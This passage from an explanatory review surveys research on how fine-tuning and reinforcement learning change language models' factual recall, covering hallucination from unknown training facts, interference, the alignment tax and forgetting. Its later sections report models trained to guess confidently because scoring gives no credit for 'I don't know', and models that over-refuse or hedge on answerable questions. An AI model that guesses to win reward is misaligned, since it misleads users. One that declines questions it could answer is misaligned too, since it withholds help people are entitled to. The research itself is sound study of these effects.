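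The other study, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), includes a baseline that most comparisons lack, a measurement from before the model learned each fact. The researchers taught a model new facts one after another and tracked the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating each fact. They set the value before learning to 0 and the value just afterwards to 1, so complete erasure would return a fact to about 0. Some facts learned from repeated statements later became so inaccessible that the model couldn't answer any question about them, but these facts still averaged about 0.69. In the failed cases, about two-thirds of the model's answers gave the fact it had learned most recently, so new training had caused confusion between facts while much of the older learning remained.

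## Training experiments that produce or prevent wrong answers

Researchers can't tell which part of post-training changed an answer by comparing a finished chat model with its base model. Llama-2's chat models went through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, and either stage could have changed "Peter Blake" to "Patrick Caulfield". To separate the effects of the stages, researchers have to train several copies of the same model and change one thing at a time.

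Training experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can make a model fail questions it used to answer reliably, especially when the training examples contain facts it hadn't already learned. Reinforcement learning can make a model lose correct answers or recover them, depending on what the training rewards.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

The example answers in supervised fine-tuning often contain facts that the base model never learned. By 2024, several researchers suspected that training a model to state such facts teaches it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S.

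The researchers first sorted facts by how well the model knew them, using ten prompts with different solved examples. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was right under all ten prompts, and "maybe known" if it was right under only some. It was "weakly known" if the right answer appeared only in random samples, and "unknown" if it appeared in none of 160 samples. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal numbers of questions from each group and tested them on other facts.

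| Training questions | Highly known facts, training stopped early | Highly known facts, after 50 passes | All test questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 25.8% |

After 50 training passes over the unknown facts, the model missed more than 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly under every prompt. All the copies were trained on the same question format for the same number of passes, so neither format nor training length can explain the difference.

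Fifty passes is far more than chat training normally uses, and stopping after five to ten avoided most of the damage. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so by then it had learned most of the known examples in a mixed training set but few of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the effect as

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If it learns unknown facts amounting to a tenth of the set, its test accuracy drops by about 0.8 points. On kinds of question that weren't in the training data, the same amount costs about 0.3 points. Learning where obscure places are can therefore cause some errors about who founded a company.

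When a model was trained on a set of questions, half of which it didn't know the answers to, replacing those answers with "I don't know" raised its accuracy on the test questions it chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so it got about 36% of them all right, compared with 43.0% without the change. The change made its answers more reliable partly by making it decline questions it could have answered.

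### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the form that wrong answers take, using the base version of Llama-2 7B. When a training example requires a fact the model lacks, the model can still reduce its error by learning which answers are common among such examples. The best "blind guess" of this kind ignores the question entirely:

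P_guess = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer for example i, and L is the training loss. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

To test the prediction, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On familiar test questions, the model still favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

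In experiments on TriviaQA, a model learned to decline questions it couldn't answer only when the "I don't know" labels in its training data matched gaps in its knowledge. When researchers gave that label to the unfamiliar training questions, the model learned to decline unfamiliar test questions. When they gave the same number of labels to questions chosen at random, it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

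If the training answers are names, the fallback will be a plausible name. This explains why an error like "Caulfield" is a name, but not why the model used a fallback on a question that its base version had answered.

### How a wrong name can win without erasure

One explanation comes from Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They analysed a one-layer network that answers a question from two inputs, the subject (such as the title of a painting) and the relation (such as "who is the artist?"). They define the salience of a fact as how strongly the subject alone points to the right answer:

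salience = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

Here φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and the matrix W stores the facts. Other parameters determine how much attention the network pays to the subject and how much to the relation. Ghosal and colleagues proved that a network can answer every question correctly with equal attention to both, and then get some wrong when only the attention changes. The errors begin when attention to the subject falls below a threshold, which is higher for weakly stored (low-salience) facts, so the network gets those wrong first.

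With some invented numbers, this is how "Blake" could become "Caulfield":

1. In the base model, the painting's title adds 4 to the score for Blake and nothing to the score for Caulfield. The words "British artist" add 1 for Blake and 2 for Caulfield. With equal attention to both, Blake averages 2.5 and Caulfield 1.
2. Fine-tuning includes questions about other works that the model barely knows. Their titles are little help, so the model reduces its error by relying more on general cues like "British artist", which at least lead to an artist's name.
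3. The title's share of the attention falls from 50% to 10%. Blake now scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and Caulfield scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
4. The model answers "Caulfield", although the title still adds 4 to Blake's score whenever the model attends to it. A prompt or further training that restored the attention would bring "Blake" back.

Ghosal and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the less-known half of three question sets. Training on the better-known half gave 7% higher accuracy on MMLU, 6% higher on PopQA and 4% higher on EntityQuestions. The theory predicts this result, but so would any other account in which training on obscure facts lowers accuracy.

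### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues' small Qwen model lost about 15 points on well-known facts while learning new ones. To look for the cause, they taught the model which country each of thousands of made-up places is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two more sets had names with one or two parts replaced by pieces of code. The model learned all the new facts with every set of names. The table shows how much it lost on real facts after learning 10,000 new ones.

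| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Accuracy lost on real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the loss reached 39 points for realistic names but stayed at or below 4 for codes. If the model had run out of capacity to store facts, the codes should have caused as large a loss as the names. Kaplan and colleagues also argue that a general habit of guessing would have spread regardless of the names. This argument is less certain, because the model could have learned to guess only about places whose names look like codes. A general habit would also more easily explain why unknown facts caused errors on other kinds of question in the PaLM experiment.

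They explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that adds its facts together. The score for an answer y to a question about a subject x is

score(y, x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

where k_x represents the subject, u_y the answer, and W is the sum of all the stored links. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score for Greece in questions about similar subjects, including Milan. The link between Milan and Italy is still part of the sum, but Greece can overtake Italy. The chance of this grows as the following ratio shrinks:

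m / (η √(M ρ² / d))

In this formula, m is the right answer's lead before training, η is the learning rate, M is the number of new facts, ρ² is their average squared similarity to the old subject, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. Halving the right answer's lead has the same effect as learning four times as many new facts. If a model only slightly preferred Gavaskar to Tendulkar, learning new facts could easily switch its answer to Tendulkar.

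A model may also give newly learned answers where they don't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reviews earlier work which found that names learned as new answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained only some parts of the network on a mixture of known and unknown facts. The result fits poorly with the theory that shifts of attention hide facts.

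| Parts trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, was enough to cause all the damage, while training only the attention layers caused very little. But the experiment used only facts that the model knew very well, which are the facts best protected under Ghosal and colleagues' threshold. Repeating the experiment with weakly known facts would be a fairer test of their theory.

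Both theories describe how a plausible wrong entity can replace a right answer that the network still stores, but neither proves that this happens in a large model. Kaplan and colleagues say only that interference may damage recall without erasing the knowledge.

### Unknown facts in ordinary chat data

Chat training uses essays, advice and code as well as short factual questions, so it could do less damage. Kaplan and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. The second column shows how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's responses in a standard comparison.

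| Training | Responses preferred | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard fine-tuning left the model's accuracy only 2.5 points below where it started. But accuracy rose early in training, to as much as 86.9% in the best run, probably because the model was learning how to answer, and then fell 7.4 points from that peak. A before-and-after comparison can therefore understate the damage to recall, because gains from better formatting offset part of it. The two remedies avoided most of the loss and still improved the responses.

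*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a chat dataset is new to a base model. The researchers took 3,468 opening questions and human-written replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and split the replies into separate claims. Another model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base version of Qwen3 4B answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to at most two contradicted it. By this measure, the base model knew 79.4% of the claims, so about a fifth were new to it.

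They then had a language model rewrite the replies without the unknown claims, or replace a reply with a refusal if too little remained. The table compares fine-tuning on the original replies with fine-tuning on the rewritten ones, using biographies of 500 people.

| Training replies | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
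| Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The second model was more accurate, but it declined to write half the biographies and stated only half as many true facts. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that its higher accuracy comes mostly from more cautious answering, not better recall.

A follow-up experiment shows how unknown claims remove that caution. It compared three models trained on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary replies and 302 refusals. Only the factual claims in the ordinary replies differed.

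| Known claims among the factual claims | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had seen the same number of refusals, so the unknown claims must have made the difference. Kang and colleagues' results with randomly placed "I don't know" labels suggest that when a model is trained to refuse in some replies and state facts it doesn't know in others, its own ignorance is no longer a reliable sign that it should refuse. Here, making half the claims unknown did nearly all the harm, whereas in the PaLM experiment the damage grew steadily with each unknown fact learned.

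### The alignment tax

The experiments described so far use only supervised fine-tuning. The best-known evidence that RLHF can make a model worse comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which calls the loss an "alignment tax". The final InstructGPT models lost little on public benchmarks because OpenAI had added a remedy. The paper also reports scores for each training stage without that remedy, for the 175-billion-parameter models with solved examples in the prompt.

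| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that need arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On the first three tests, most of the loss came from RLHF. But none of the four tests measures recall of facts. SQuAD and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, so a lower score there can't mean that the model forgot it. Both also score an answer by its word overlap with a short reference, so a longer answer would score lower even if it were right. These figures are therefore weak evidence that RLHF erases facts, although the alignment tax is often mentioned alongside forgetting.

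OpenAI's remedy was to alternate RLHF updates with ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. OpenAI also tried strengthening the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model, but even 100 times the default strength didn't restore a smaller model's performance on SQuAD and DROP. This penalty may do little to protect other abilities because it applies only to the model's responses to users' prompts, whereas the penalty in *Knowing but Not Saying* applies to general text.

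In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the preference stage by comparing scores with those at the end of supervised fine-tuning. They had OpenLLaMA-3B write several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the response that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Scores on a group of multiple-choice tests, including school science, rose at first and then fell.

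The best remedy they found was to average the parameters from before and after this stage:

θ_average = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, with a weight α varied between 0 and 1, gave a better balance of reward and retained ability than nearly all the other methods tested. Like restoring old parameter values, averaging could bring back a fact whether RLHF had erased it or only made it harder to reach.

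In Thakur and colleagues' exam, the drop in correct answers from base to chat model was about as large for Mistral 7B as for Llama-2 70B. The Mistral result can't establish whether such a drop requires RLHF, because the two Mistral models aren't a matched base and chat pair.

### Following one model through its training

The public copies of OLMo 3 from each stage of post-training allow a cleaner comparison. Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter instruct model on the same 500 biographies. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The third stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for responses that a program can verify, such as correct maths answers.

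| After this stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

After preference training, the model wrote 300 biographies instead of 491 but stated more true facts in total, with about 17 per biography compared with 9. Declining to write about obscure people can't explain this increase, because it would raise the share of true claims but not their total number. On a broader set of 500 topics, the total number of true facts also rose, from 6,939 to 7,566, and was 7,235 after reinforcement learning.

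This makes it unlikely that preference training caused a general loss of knowledge in OLMo 3. The model could still have lost particular facts, since the gains from longer and more detailed biographies would hide those losses. The comparison also has no scores for the base model, so it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning had already caused a loss of knowledge.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

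Several recent studies found that reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised fine-tuning, the opposite of what InstructGPT's results suggest. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry or the use of software tools. Some copies learned from example answers, and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded only success at the task. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then compared models that had become equally good at the new task. Those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their ability on six older benchmarks, while those trained on examples lost much more.

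Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does, because it samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model towards answers someone else wrote, however different they are from its own.

They demonstrated this with a small network that had to recognize whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image. The supervised examples insisted on an arbitrary choice among the right digits, while reinforcement learning let the network keep the ones it already preferred. How much the network forgot about an older task, recognizing clothes, depended on how far its answers on the new task had moved:

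drift = E[D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

where π₀ gives the original network's answer probabilities and π those of the trained one. This drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models.

The training method made little difference to forgetting when the drift was the same. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised examples as close as possible to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning another copy of it on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved old abilities about as well as reinforcement learning did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports only slightly more forgetting from this kind of fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning.

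How much a model forgets can depend heavily on the source of its training examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. On one difficult science test, the fine-tuned Qwen model beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to examples that contradict the model's confident predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning forces the model to learn these examples anyway.

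Drift may also reconcile these results with the alignment tax. The newer experiments rewarded success at one narrow task, which a model can achieve with small changes. RLHF rewards responses that a preference model scores highly across all kinds of conversation, and Lin and colleagues found that the tax grew as the reward increased. If drift does explain the difference, the newer studies don't establish that Llama-2's RLHF was harmless. Those studies also included little open-ended recall in their tests of old abilities.

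### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can also target recall directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues rewarded three instruct models for answering trivia questions correctly without first reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so training couldn't supply the answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

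| Further training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

The other two models improved similarly, except on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions that the models almost never answered correctly. Training on one set of questions also usually improved scores on the others.

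Reinforcement learning seems to have made the models better at producing facts they already stored. When a model first got a question wrong, training corrected the answer about 52% of the time if 9 to 16 of 128 samples taken before training had been right, and about 84% of the time if at least 65 had been right. After training, one or two samples were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 had been before. With 256 samples, the original models did almost as well as the trained ones.

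The most useful training questions, which a model had failed in all 128 samples, made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. The model occasionally got one right during training, and the reward then made that answer more likely. Llama reached only 32.1% on Natural Questions when the reward required an exact match, compared with 46.4% when a language model judged the meaning, because many correct answers failed the exact match and earned no reward.

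Yang and colleagues didn't test the original base models, so these gains don't show that post-training had hidden the facts. Some answers may have been just as hard to get from those models.

### When guessing pays

A reward for correct answers also affects whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Suppose it has a probability p of being right, and the scoring gives r for a right answer, w for a wrong one and s for "I don't know". Guessing pays better on average when

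p·r + (1 − p)·w > s

Kang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B by reinforcement learning with two versions of this scoring. The table compares both with an ordinary accuracy score.

| Scoring | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0% |
| Kang and colleagues, no credit for declining | +2 | −3 | −3 | above 0% |
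| Kang and colleagues, declining costs nothing | +2 | −3 | 0 | above 60% |

As questions became less familiar, the model trained without credit for declining guessed more often, while the other said "I don't know" more often. Wrong answers received the same penalty in both versions, so penalizing errors isn't enough to discourage guessing if declining receives an equal penalty.

Most factual tests, including Thakur and colleagues' exam, use ordinary accuracy, which gives no credit for "I don't know", so training for high scores on them encourages guessing. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Kalai and others argue that common training and testing methods have this effect. Yang and colleagues' reward also gave nothing for "I don't know", so some of their improvement may come from guesses on questions the models would previously have declined. But an incentive to guess can't by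 itself explain why a model answers "Caulfield" when it could answer "Blake", because the right name would score higher, so something else must first have made "Caulfield" the more probable answer.

Human preference rewards accuracy less directly. A rater who doesn't know who made "The First Real Target" has no reason to prefer "Peter Blake" to "Patrick Caulfield", and may prefer either name to an admission of ignorance. A reward model trained on such ratings can be just as unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the reward model later rated false unfamiliar answers as correct, and when they were all wrong, it rated true ones as wrong. When they used reward models to train other models, rating false answers as correct did more harm than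 rating true answers as wrong.

Raters can also push a model toward hedging. OpenAI told its raters to reward "epistemic humility", and its researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. On TruthfulQA, the largest model trained with RLHF but without the remedy gave true answers to 75.5% of questions, and nearly all of those answers were informative. When the prompt told it to say "I have no comment" if it was unsure, 94.4% of its answers were true, but only 58.8% were both true and informative.
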